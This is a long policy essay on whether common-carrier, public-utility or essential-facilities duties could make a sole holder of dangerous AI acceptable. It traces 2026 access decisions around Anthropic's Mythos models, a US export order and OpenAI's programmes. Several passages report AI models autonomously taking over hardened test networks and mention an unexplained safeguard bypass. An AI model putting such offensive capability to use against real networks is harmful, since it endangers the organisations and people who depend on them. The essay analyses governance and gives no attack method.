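# Common-carrier and public-utility access duties for a sole holder of dangerous AI

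## The bargain between monopoly and the duty to serve

Common-carrier and public-utility duties are legal obligations to serve the public on fair terms. Railways, power companies and telephone networks have had these duties for generations, often because their customers had no other supplier. People would be similarly dependent on a single body if it controlled an artificial intelligence (AI) capability too dangerous for general release, such as the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. If only one body is allowed to hold such a capability, can a duty to serve others on fair terms make that acceptable to them?

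The *sole holder* is the one company, state or international body that controls the capability, either by law or because nobody else can build it. An *excluded party* is a state, firm or researcher that does not control the capability and is forbidden or unable to build its own. An *access duty* is a legal obligation on the holder to let others use the capability, or benefit from it, on stated terms.

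### Why a single holder, and at whose cost

Some proposals for governing AI could lead to a single holder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that could eventually absorb the remaining private developers. This would take the world "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers making the creation of a global project a condition for relaxing a treaty that restricts AI development.

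The security case for a sole holder rests mostly on limiting how many organisations have a model and how many people can use it. Each organisation that keeps a copy of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run) gives thieves another place to break in and adds employees who could leak secrets. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the West's efforts to build human-level AI, adds that one project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on them, probably with government help. The textbook page *What is an AI singleton?* points out that the more people can use an advanced system, the more likely it is that one of them will do harm with it. A holder without competitors could also take its time, since competitive pressure may push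 producers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, as Vipra and Korinek (2023) note in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*.

This case is weaker than it looks. A single project would be a more valuable target, and Forethought expects it might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, its staff and buildings could give attackers more ways in than several small projects combined. Forethought thinks centralising is more likely to stop less capable attackers from stealing the weights than to stop China, which has the skill and would have even more reason to try. It tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do net harm because it would concentrate power.

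Everyone outside bears part of that harm. Competing suppliers have reason to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money, and a single project would lack that incentive. Fewer people outside the project would have the expertise to expose malpractice. Researchers would also lose some independence. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a drift towards a world where a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier and which lines of research they may follow. Under a sole holder, researchers would have no other company to turn to. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* concedes that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any one signatory, which makes it an unusual thing for a state to want. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* imagines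 the United States and China monopolising offensive AI together. It suggests that this would secure the world reasonably well, but raises the concern that the rest of humanity would live subject to the two governments' whims.

Without an access duty, the excluded parties have no claim on the holder. The first project to reach human-level AI might hand power back to others, but according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, that would be "the project's choice". A duty would replace that choice with an obligation. Forethought's earlier note on a single Western project suggests a similar arrangement, in which many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The note also contains the main objection. A company with competitors has to serve customers to survive, whereas a sole holder would serve them because of a policy, which those in charge could more easily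 reverse.

### Three legal traditions

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that he sees a future where intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water". *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) quotes the remark and explains that the word covers railways, pipelines, the post and banking, and once covered wharves, grain elevators and blacksmiths. Judges and legislators decided which businesses qualified by analogy, without a checklist. For an excluded party, the label matters less than who owes the duty, to whom, and who can enforce it, and the relevant traditions differ considerably on these points.

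| Tradition | Who owes the duty | To whom | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common carriage | A business that offers to carry goods or people for the public; innkeepers owe a similar duty | Anyone who asks and can pay | The refused customer, by suing; in modern industries often a regulator as well |
| Public-utility regulation | The provider of an essential service, usually a monopoly | Everyone in the area it serves | A regulator that supervises service and prices, with the courts behind it |
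| Essential facilities | A dominant firm that controls an input others need | Firms that need the input in order to compete | A competition authority, or the refused firm in court |

A *common carrier* is a business that must serve all who ask and can pay, without unreasonable discrimination. The idea is medieval. Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (2024) describes a farmer trying to get his crop to market. A local lord with his own crops to sell could order the ferry operator to turn the farmer away, and English common law responded by imposing a "duty to deal". Innkeepers came under a similar duty, which judges justified on the grounds that a traveller might arrive late at night, far from home, on roads where there were robbers. Ray, in *Off the Rails*, a history of the American doctrine and its English roots, stresses that the duty followed from the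 public offer, because a man who hung out a sign and opened his house to travellers had in effect promised to take them in. A refused customer could sue without a statute. An innkeeper did not need a monopoly to owe this duty, and the law seems never to have excused one because there was another inn nearby.

Common carriage duties can apply even to businesses with plenty of competitors. *Common Carriage's Domain* (Yoo, 2018) gives taxis and trucks as examples. But if the duty depends on a public offer to serve, a firm can escape it by never making one, as when a laboratory keeps its most dangerous model in-house.

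A *public utility* is a provider of an essential service, usually a monopoly, whose duty to serve and whose prices a regulator supervises. Many utilities are *natural monopolies*, meaning that one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Water mains are an example, since nobody gains from a second set of pipes under the same street. The government therefore gives one company a franchise, often an exclusive one, and the company takes on a duty to the public in return. Ray calls this a "regulatory bargain". On his reading of the older cases, the duty came from accepting the franchise, not from being a natural monopoly, although natural monopoly was often the reason for granting the franchise.

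Railways belonged to both traditions. They were common carriers because they offered to carry passengers and freight for the public, and they came under the franchise bargain because they used the state's power to take land for their tracks.

Essential-facilities doctrine is part of competition law and has a narrower purpose. An *essential facility* is an input that a dominant firm controls and that others need in order to compete but cannot reasonably duplicate. If one railway owns the only bridge into a city and refuses to let competing railways cross it, a court or competition authority may order it to share the bridge. The order protects competition between railways, and passengers benefit only indirectly. It also comes after a refusal and a dispute, whereas a utility must publish its terms before any customer asks for service.

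Vipra and Korinek single out the danger that the producer of a leading model extends its market power into the businesses that depend on the model, and the doctrine does address this danger. A security company would have this kind of complaint if the sole holder refused it access while selling a competing security service. A hospital that only wanted its network protected would not, because it does not compete in the security market.

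### The bargain at work: an electricity franchise

A town that wants electric power could let two companies string wires down every street, but customers would then pay for two networks where one would do. So the town council grants one company the exclusive right to run lines along its streets. In return, the company must connect every household and business on those streets that asks and can pay.

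A regulator then limits what the company can charge through a *rate review*, which examines whether prices are just and reasonable given the company's costs and a fair return. The company must also avoid *undue discrimination*, which means treating similarly situated customers differently without a reason the law accepts. A bakery and a laundry that draw the same amount of power at the same hours pay the same rate. A foundry that draws its power at night, when the generators would otherwise stand idle, may pay less because it costs less to serve. Charging the foundry less because the mayor owns it would be undue discrimination.

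Yoo finds the core of common carriage in the duty to serve, non-discrimination and the regulation of rates, and utilities owe much the same. These obligations depend on one another because a monopolist freed from one could evade the others. If it had to serve everyone but could set its own prices, it could quote an unwelcome customer a price nobody would pay, while a monopolist bound only by a price ceiling could decline to serve. In 1891 an Oregon water company argued that it had to respect its maximum price only if it chose to supply water at all. The court, in Ray's account, held that a company allowed to lay pipes under the streets had taken on a duty to supply the people living along them.

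The town gives up competition, and in return the company gives up the freedom to choose its customers and set its own prices. The exchange is stable because the company's duty to serve is mostly in its own interest. Once the wires are up, each new customer helps to pay for them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An electric utility can safely sell to almost anyone. It needs to know that the customer's wiring is sound and that the customer pays the bill, but it has little reason to ask what the power is for. The utility has a monopoly because a second network would be wasteful, whereas dangerous AI has a sole holder because some users must not have the capability. Any customer the holder admits might be an attacker, so each one slightly reduces the safety that justified the monopoly.

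Recent tests suggest what the holder would be selling. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a hardened imitation of a company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run of the stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended, so the result does not show that a real, well-staffed company would fall in the same way. Even so, the holder could not ignore what a customer did with a $168 purchase, as an electricity company can.

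Utility law also has aims that fit badly here. Sitaraman's list of them includes wider, ideally universal, access to the service and faster growth of the industry. People who want a sole holder generally want the opposite for the most dangerous capabilities. AI is also an awkward product to regulate this way. Yoo argues that common carriage works best for commodities, with simple connections between the regulated product and its neighbours, stable technology and steady demand. Electricity meets those conditions fairly well, but AI technology changes quickly. In the British tests, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never took over the network that its successors took over every time. If a regulator spent a year settling fair terms for the older model, the product would be rather different by the time it finished.

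A duty to serve need not be a duty to serve everybody. The old carriers could turn away people who made disturbances, and even people of "suspicious" character. Steamboats made such refusals only occasionally, but deciding whom to refuse would be central to the business of a sole holder of dangerous AI. An outsider may be unable to tell a refusal made for safety from one meant to keep a competitor down or put pressure on a foreign government. An electricity regulator can compare two bills, but a reviewer checking this kind of refusal would have to know what the holder knew about the customer, and perhaps what the model can do.

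### The sole holder is a supposition

In 2026 no single body had a monopoly on capabilities of this kind. Governments and companies did restrict particular models, and in June the US Commerce Department briefly forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its newest ones (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). But several laboratories had models of comparable strength, and the lead moved between them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which a group of large American firms received in April, scored 57.2 on a test of the ability to write working exploits, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that by December OpenAI's newer models were far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding ways into a network. Mythos, however, had been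 tested in April on a weaker network.

Models that anyone can download were not far behind. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report based on a WIRED article, describes tests by the evaluation company Vals on two simulated corporate networks. An OpenAI model available only through a restricted programme met about 81% of the objectives, and a downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's. There, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. Each attempt cost two or three dollars with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. Nobody can now have exclusive control of AI at DeepSeek's level of skill, so the supposition of a sole holder can only concern capabilities beyond what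 people can already download.

A sole holder could still emerge in more than one way. Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, because training a model costs a great deal and running it for one more customer costs very little. The market had not reached that point in 2026, though rising training costs could yet push it there. One or more governments could also create a sole holder by forbidding everyone else to build the capability. A government that does this is in effect granting a franchise, and it can attach conditions such as a duty to serve. A company that has outcompeted its rivals may have accepted no privilege that obliges it to serve the public.

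## How access to the most dangerous models was granted and refused in 2026

The closest real case to a sole holder began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the reason was that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had competitors and no duty to provide access, but for a while it had a model that governments and companies wanted and could not get elsewhere in quite the same form, and it chose who could use it.

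### The first partners

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared the model with organisations that would use it for defence. The company named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

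There was a good argument for starting with organisations like these. When the maintainers of a widely used program repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people without access to the model. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The maintainers fixed the flaw, and any company with an OpenBSD firewall could then install the repair.

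Security firms outside the programme were at a disadvantage because they had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which now had a better tool. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes security vendors, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure rushing to get access. Organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for two months.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. They came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and the company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

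This was a reason for the choice, but not a rule that an outsider could apply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic also declined to name the new participants. Secrecy may have been sensible, since thieves could use a public list to look for a way in to the model. But a water company that Anthropic had turned down could not find out whether a similar one had been given access. Undue discrimination is judged by comparing customers, and nobody outside Anthropic could compare them.

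Project Glasswing was also very small compared with the need Anthropic described. The company expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Even if the number was only 200,000, the programme had reached one in a thousand of them.

### Governments outside the programme

Most governments also had no access at first. Of the first 40 or so organisations given access to Anthropic's Mythos model, only the UK's AI Security Institute was outside the United States, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026), a Slovak report. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, had to negotiate for several weeks before Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic made the offer at a meeting in San Francisco in late May, and the Commission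 confirmed it on 1 June.

The two sides still had to agree on terms. Info.sk reported that one sensitive question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. A household does not have to negotiate what the power company may inspect in exchange for electricity. The EU had no published terms to cite and no regulator to complain to, so any condition could be part of the deal.

Exclusion also led some Europeans to call for a European model of the same kind. The security case for a sole holder depends on others not building the capability, but the longer a capable state waits for access, the more reason it has to start its own project.

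India had to prepare for Mythos without being able to examine it. In April its finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, held a high-level meeting on the risk to Indian banks, which were told to take precautions and hire the best security specialists they could find. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* also cites a Financial Times report of 4 June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for "offensive cyber operations", with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. If that report is right, India was seeking the model for defence from a company that was helping another state use it in offensive operations.

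### The order of 12 June

Anthropic announced two versions of the model's successor on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, which the company offered to users of the preview, was the same underlying model with certain safeguards removed.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic considered a narrow weakness with minor results.

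The order used export controls, which normally govern the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. They can also treat a foreigner's use of controlled technology inside the country as a "deemed export". The National Law Review (2026) describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic responded to the restriction on foreigners by switching both models off for everyone, Americans included. It had to comply immediately and, as it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5*, had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Asking each user for a passport would not have been enough, because many companies connect their own software to a model, and a request may come from a sales tool or an automated programming system that staff of several nationalities share. The National Law Review warned companies that they might have to trace all such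 connections, including indirect ones.

The order did not cover Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early users kept access, including Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos. Whether an organisation lost service depended on the version it was using and had little to do with how much it was trusted. Constantin describes ENISA as cut off, but the agency had not yet settled the terms of its access, so it mainly lost the prospect of service.

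Ten days before the order, Anthropic had said that it intended future expansions of Project Glasswing to include organisations overseas. It had not changed its mind, and it disagreed with the order, arguing that the government should block unsafe releases only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But it complied the same evening, so a foreign customer who fully trusted Anthropic's good faith could still have lost the model overnight. A duty that bound the company but not its government would not have helped that customer. Whether anything can bind the government is a separate question.

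### How the restrictions ended

Hale (2026) reported in *'Way out of line'* that by 24 June the US government was facing a lawsuit over the restrictions. The government withdrew them six days later, which left a court little time to rule.

The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to what CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) describes as some "trusted partners", including more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July.

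Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, to assign teams of researchers to work on the government's concerns, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score weaknesses in safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). These promises may well make another sudden order less likely, but they were made to the US government and don't assure customers in Paris or Delhi of continued service.

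Bove also reports that the Department of Defense had earlier designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That dispute makes the episode harder to judge. None of this shows that the June order had a motive other than security, but outsiders could not check the government's explanation, because the government had published no evidence and the company said it had received only a verbal account. Anthropic also had reasons to end its conflict with the government, including its federal contracts and a planned sale of shares to the public.

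Foreign institutions did not get Mythos back when the licence requirement ended. ENISA and Anthropic kept negotiating the type and scope of access, and the Commission could not confirm until 10 September that the agency had Mythos 5 and was testing it. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. The British institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original, did not receive it either, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

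The delay left defenders in the EU less time to repair their systems before attackers had the same tools. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. The EU had spent five months of that period in talks. If an access duty guaranteed "the model" without specifying a version or a deadline, a company could fully comply by supplying an outdated model just before access to it stopped being useful.

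The order also annoyed America's closest allies. It had barred Australian security agencies, and Australians employed in AI in the United States, from working with Mythos. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, later argued that the government should not have withheld the model from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports both her view and that of David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation. He wanted Australia to be among the first to get access but understood why American companies and officials were careful about who got it.

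### From a chosen list to published rules

Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 in August without letting many more people use it directly. It began offering a *results-only service*, in which the holder runs the model for the customer and hands over only the result, such as a software patch. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they owned and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they could not ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly.

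The company also planned to let other security firms build Mythos 5 into their products. Because the scanning service, Claude Security, was Anthropic's own product, a firm that wanted to sell a competing scanner based on the same model would need permission from a competitor.

Anthropic made direct use much more open on 6 October by expanding its Cyber Verification Program. The program is a form of *screened access*, in which the holder checks users, lets them use a model through its servers, and monitors that use. Applicants could now choose between three levels, each with a Mythos model.

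| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but longer at times of high demand |
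| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, to test them | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

By December the company had also published a description of much of the evidence it wanted from applicants. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, for example, needed a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services, and proof of recent work. An applicant could check most of these requirements before applying. The complaint that nobody knew the criteria was fair from April until October, but it is no longer generally accurate.

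Anthropic still kept a good deal of discretion, because meeting the listed conditions did not guarantee approval. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists several broader grounds on which an organisation may be refused, including its legal and regulatory environment, the risk of being compelled to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A firm can hire another certified tester, but it can do little about the laws of the country where it operates. The caution about intelligence customers is also in some tension with the report about the National Security Agency.

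Applicants for Specialized Access faced a review "in collaboration with the US government". Members of Project Glasswing moved to this level without new approval for current models, so an organisation that Anthropic had picked privately in April could skip a review that a similar newcomer had to pass. The US government had dropped its licence requirement in June, but by arrangement with Anthropic it now helped decide who could use the models at the highest access level, in the United States and abroad. A foreign applicant could not see how much weight the government's opinion carried.

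An unsuccessful applicant could reapply after seven days. The later version of the *Cyber Verification Program* page offers no appeal to an outside body, and Anthropic could narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it saw activity that violated its policies. Security firms also needed separate approval for each service they sold to clients. In December Anthropic was accepting applications for services in which the firm's own staff operated the model and for some defensive products that gave customers no direct control over it, but not yet for products that let customers write their own instructions.

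The programme normally required organisations with access to let Anthropic retain their data so that it could detect misuse, though there were some exceptions for those with special arrangements. Monitoring is a reasonable condition for a tool that can break into networks, but if a government used the model to scan its own critical systems, a foreign company could end up holding a list of their weaknesses. CERT-In, India's national agency for computer emergencies, had received access by November but was running only small, controlled experiments because it did not want to expose sensitive data on servers it did not control.

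On 1 December Anthropic made a newer model, Mythos 5.2, available to vetted American public-sector security teams through a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for US government work. The Hong Kong report *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) says approved customers there could use the model on material covered by American arms-export rules.

According to the same report, some of the organisations in the earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that the firm said used to take a larger team several months. These are the participants' own figures, and Anthropic did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been repaired. People still had to confirm each flaw and approve each repair, so an organisation with few security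 staff would have gained less from the same access.

### OpenAI as a second supplier

Throughout this period, an organisation that Anthropic refused could apply to OpenAI. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and organisations for its own programme. Those it approved could use a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards to look for flaws and study malicious software. Axios called this a two-tier system because the public had a more restricted version of the same model.

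GPT-5.5 was probably a useful substitute for Mythos Preview, though its lower score for writing exploits suggests it was weaker. In June, Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could match the capability shown in the demonstration that it believed had prompted the government's order. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the claim made the order look pointless, and a match on a few simple flaws does not mean that the models were equal on hard ones.

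When ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, finally began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, it was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's French trade report *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA could therefore study a leading model even while Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. It could also compare the two companies' terms, which a customer of an ordinary monopoly needs a regulator to do.

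This protection was limited because both companies were American, so the government that stopped Anthropic's exports in June could have stopped OpenAI's too. On 26 June, the day Washington let some American organisations have Mythos 5 again, a new OpenAI model also had only a limited release, as *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) noted. A downloadable Chinese model would have given a foreign state more independence from Washington, because nobody could switch it off remotely, but such models were weaker at the hardest attacks.

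These alternatives would not exist under a true sole holder. If Anthropic had been the only lawful supplier, ENISA could not have tested GPT-6 Astra or cited another company's terms when it asked for better ones. The June order would also have left foreign users with no lawful replacement of similar strength for as long as it lasted.

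## When the law imposes a duty to serve

A party denied access to a sole holder's model would first look for an existing law that required the holder to serve it. Courts and legislatures have imposed such duties on businesses that offered to serve the public, businesses that whole communities depended on, natural monopolies, and firms that controlled something their competitors needed. A sole holder of dangerous AI fits several of these descriptions, but it could probably avoid most of the duties by keeping its model to itself.

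### Offering to serve the public

The duties of carriers and innkeepers follow from a public offer, so whether the holder has similar duties depends largely on what it has offered and to whom. Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, wrote that a man could keep a boat for himself and his family, but that a ferry open to all travelers needed the king's permission, had to run at the proper times and could charge only a reasonable toll. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted this passage in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), its leading early case on businesses that serve the public. A laboratory that uses its most dangerous model only to protect its own computers is like the man with the private boat.

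Anthropic's programmes are harder to classify. In April 2026 the company chose its partners privately, which looks like an ordinary business deciding whom to deal with. By October it was inviting applications under published criteria, which is closer to an innkeeper offering rooms to the public. But it kept the right to refuse applicants who met the criteria, so it could still argue that it had never offered to serve everyone. A holder that wanted to avoid a duty to serve would have a reason to return to choosing partners privately.

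A duty might also cover only part of what the holder does. If it sells a scanning service to any business that asks, it has publicly offered scan results, but it hasn't offered to let customers operate the model themselves.

### A business "affected with a public interest"

*Munn* concerned Chicago's grain elevators, tall warehouses that held crops from seven or eight western states between the railway and the ship. In 1874 nine firms controlled all fourteen of the city's elevators and agreed their prices each year. An Illinois law of 1871 required the operators to get a licence and capped the charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. Munn & Scott had no licence and charged more, and a Chicago court fined the firm $100.

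The firm argued that the state had deprived it of its property without due process of law, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Chief Justice Waite borrowed Hale's phrase and held that property becomes "affected with a public interest" when its owner uses it in a way that matters to the whole community, and that the owner must then accept public control. The elevators stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll on every bushel that passed, so the Court was prepared to treat nine firms as a "virtual" monopoly. Justice Field dissented because he thought this reasoning undermined private property.

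A sole holder would have more power over its customers than the nine firms had. If hospitals, banks and power companies could find the worst flaws in their software only with the holder's help, its business would matter to the whole community. But Illinois had already passed a law, and the Court was deciding only whether the state could do so. The Court upheld a similar law for New York's elevators in 1892, and in 1934 it stopped treating businesses affected with a public interest as a closed class. American legislatures can now regulate prices in almost any industry, but unless one chooses to act, a refused customer would have to rely on older judge-made rules.

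Waite also wrote in *Munn* that an owner may withdraw from public control "by discontinuing the use". This freedom was of little help to Munn & Scott, because a grain elevator has hardly any use except storing other people's grain. An AI holder, however, could stop serving outsiders and still use the model to protect itself, do security work for clients or help its own government.

Waite stressed that Illinois was setting the obligations of owners who chose to use their property in a particular way, not forcing anyone to give the public an interest in their property. A law that ordered a laboratory to give outsiders access to a model it had only used in-house would go further, and the laboratory might claim compensation.

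### Does AI meet the cost condition for a natural monopoly?

Natural monopoly is often a government's reason for granting a utility its franchise, and economists state the condition for it using a cost function. Let C(q) be the cost of producing a quantity q, and suppose that two or more firms divide the market's total quantity Q between them, so that firm i produces qᵢ and the qᵢ add up to Q. The market is a natural monopoly if, however the firms divide the total,

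C(Q) < ΣC(qᵢ)

The simplest case is a product with a fixed cost F and a constant cost c per unit, so that producing q units costs C(q) = F + cq. One firm spends F + cQ to supply the market's total quantity Q, while two firms spend 2F + cQ to supply the same quantity.

AI seems to fit this pattern, with training as the large fixed cost. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, like Vipra and Korinek, have argued on this basis that AI may be a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, arguing that a fixed cost should be compared with the size of the market. In their example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for its users, and brings in more than $10 billion, so the market can support more than one model.

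This is a good argument that a second firm could survive, but it doesn't show that the cost condition fails. On the same figures, serving the same customers would cost one firm $6 billion and two firms $7 billion combined, so one firm is still cheaper, though the waste from having two is modest.

Goldstein and Salib also point out that high fixed costs are not always enough to create a natural monopoly. Once a ping-pong-ball factory reaches full capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. The comparison works less well for AI training, because a company can serve more customers by copying its model onto more computers, without training it again. Their point about differences between products is more useful. If some people prefer Claude for writing code and others prefer ChatGPT for mathematics, no single product serves everyone equally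 well, and the simple formula no longer describes the market.

Goldstein and Salib's best argument is that followers catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the research that made it possible. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a company that waits two years pays an eighth of the original price. They argue that if the cost of laying railway track had fallen that quickly, a second railway would soon have been worth building.

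They also doubt that the training data from its many users will let the leading company widen its lead. Companies now improve their models mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on engineers who can design good problems than on having many users.

This account is persuasive for ordinary AI services, and the strong results of downloadable models in 2026 support it. It is less reassuring about dangerous capabilities. Goldstein and Salib describe followers as about six months behind. That delay hardly matters to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but a bank that gets a model for finding security flaws six months after its attackers may already have lost its customers' data. Excluded parties can therefore have good reason to want a duty to serve even when nobody expects the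 monopoly to last.

Goldstein and Salib would oppose utility-style regulation even if AI were a natural monopoly. They think government control of quality would be a disaster when leading experts disagree about where the technology is going, and that many companies should be free to make expensive bets. Their advice for now is to do nothing. But this advice assumes that competitors are free to enter the market, and a government that creates a sole holder bars them. Their warning about regulators still applies, and is a reason to limit the duty to who gets access and on what terms, and to leave the design of the model to the holder.

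### A monopoly created by law

A monopoly created by a government can justify a duty even if it is not a natural monopoly. In an English case of 1810, which Waite's opinion quotes at length, the London Dock Company stored wine in its warehouses at whatever price it and its customers agreed on. It then obtained the right to store imported wine before the owner had paid the import tax, a right no other warehouse in the port had. The judges held that the company could now charge only a reasonable price. Lord Ellenborough reasoned that a company which takes the benefit of a monopoly must perform the duty attached to it, and he did not ask whether one company could store wine more cheaply than two.

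Hale had reasoned the same way about wharves. The owner of an ordinary wharf could charge what he liked, but the owner of the only licensed wharf in a port, or the only wharf in a new port, had to charge reasonable rates. If a statute allows only one laboratory to build a dangerous capability, that laboratory is in much the same position as the dock company.

This is the strongest support that the old cases give an excluded party, but it has limits. The 1810 dispute was about price. Nobody doubted the importers' right to use the warehouses or feared that they would use the wine to cause harm. One judge also accepted that the company could stop using its warehouses for this purpose. A government that grants an exclusive right can prevent such a withdrawal, but it has to write continued service into the grant as a condition.

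### Essential facilities in the United States

American firms can normally refuse to deal with anyone, including competitors. The essential-facilities doctrine is an exception with roots in *Terminal Railroad* (1912). A group of railways had gained control of every crossing over the Mississippi at St Louis by acquiring two bridges and a ferry company. The government wanted the courts to break up the group, but the Supreme Court instead ordered it to admit competing railways on fair terms (Guggenberger 2021, *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy*). The two sides had to negotiate those terms themselves, and the threat of a break-up gave the group a reason to be fair.

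A court could not easily threaten to break up a sole holder, because dividing the business among several companies, each with a copy of the model, would create the extra holders that the monopoly was supposed to prevent.

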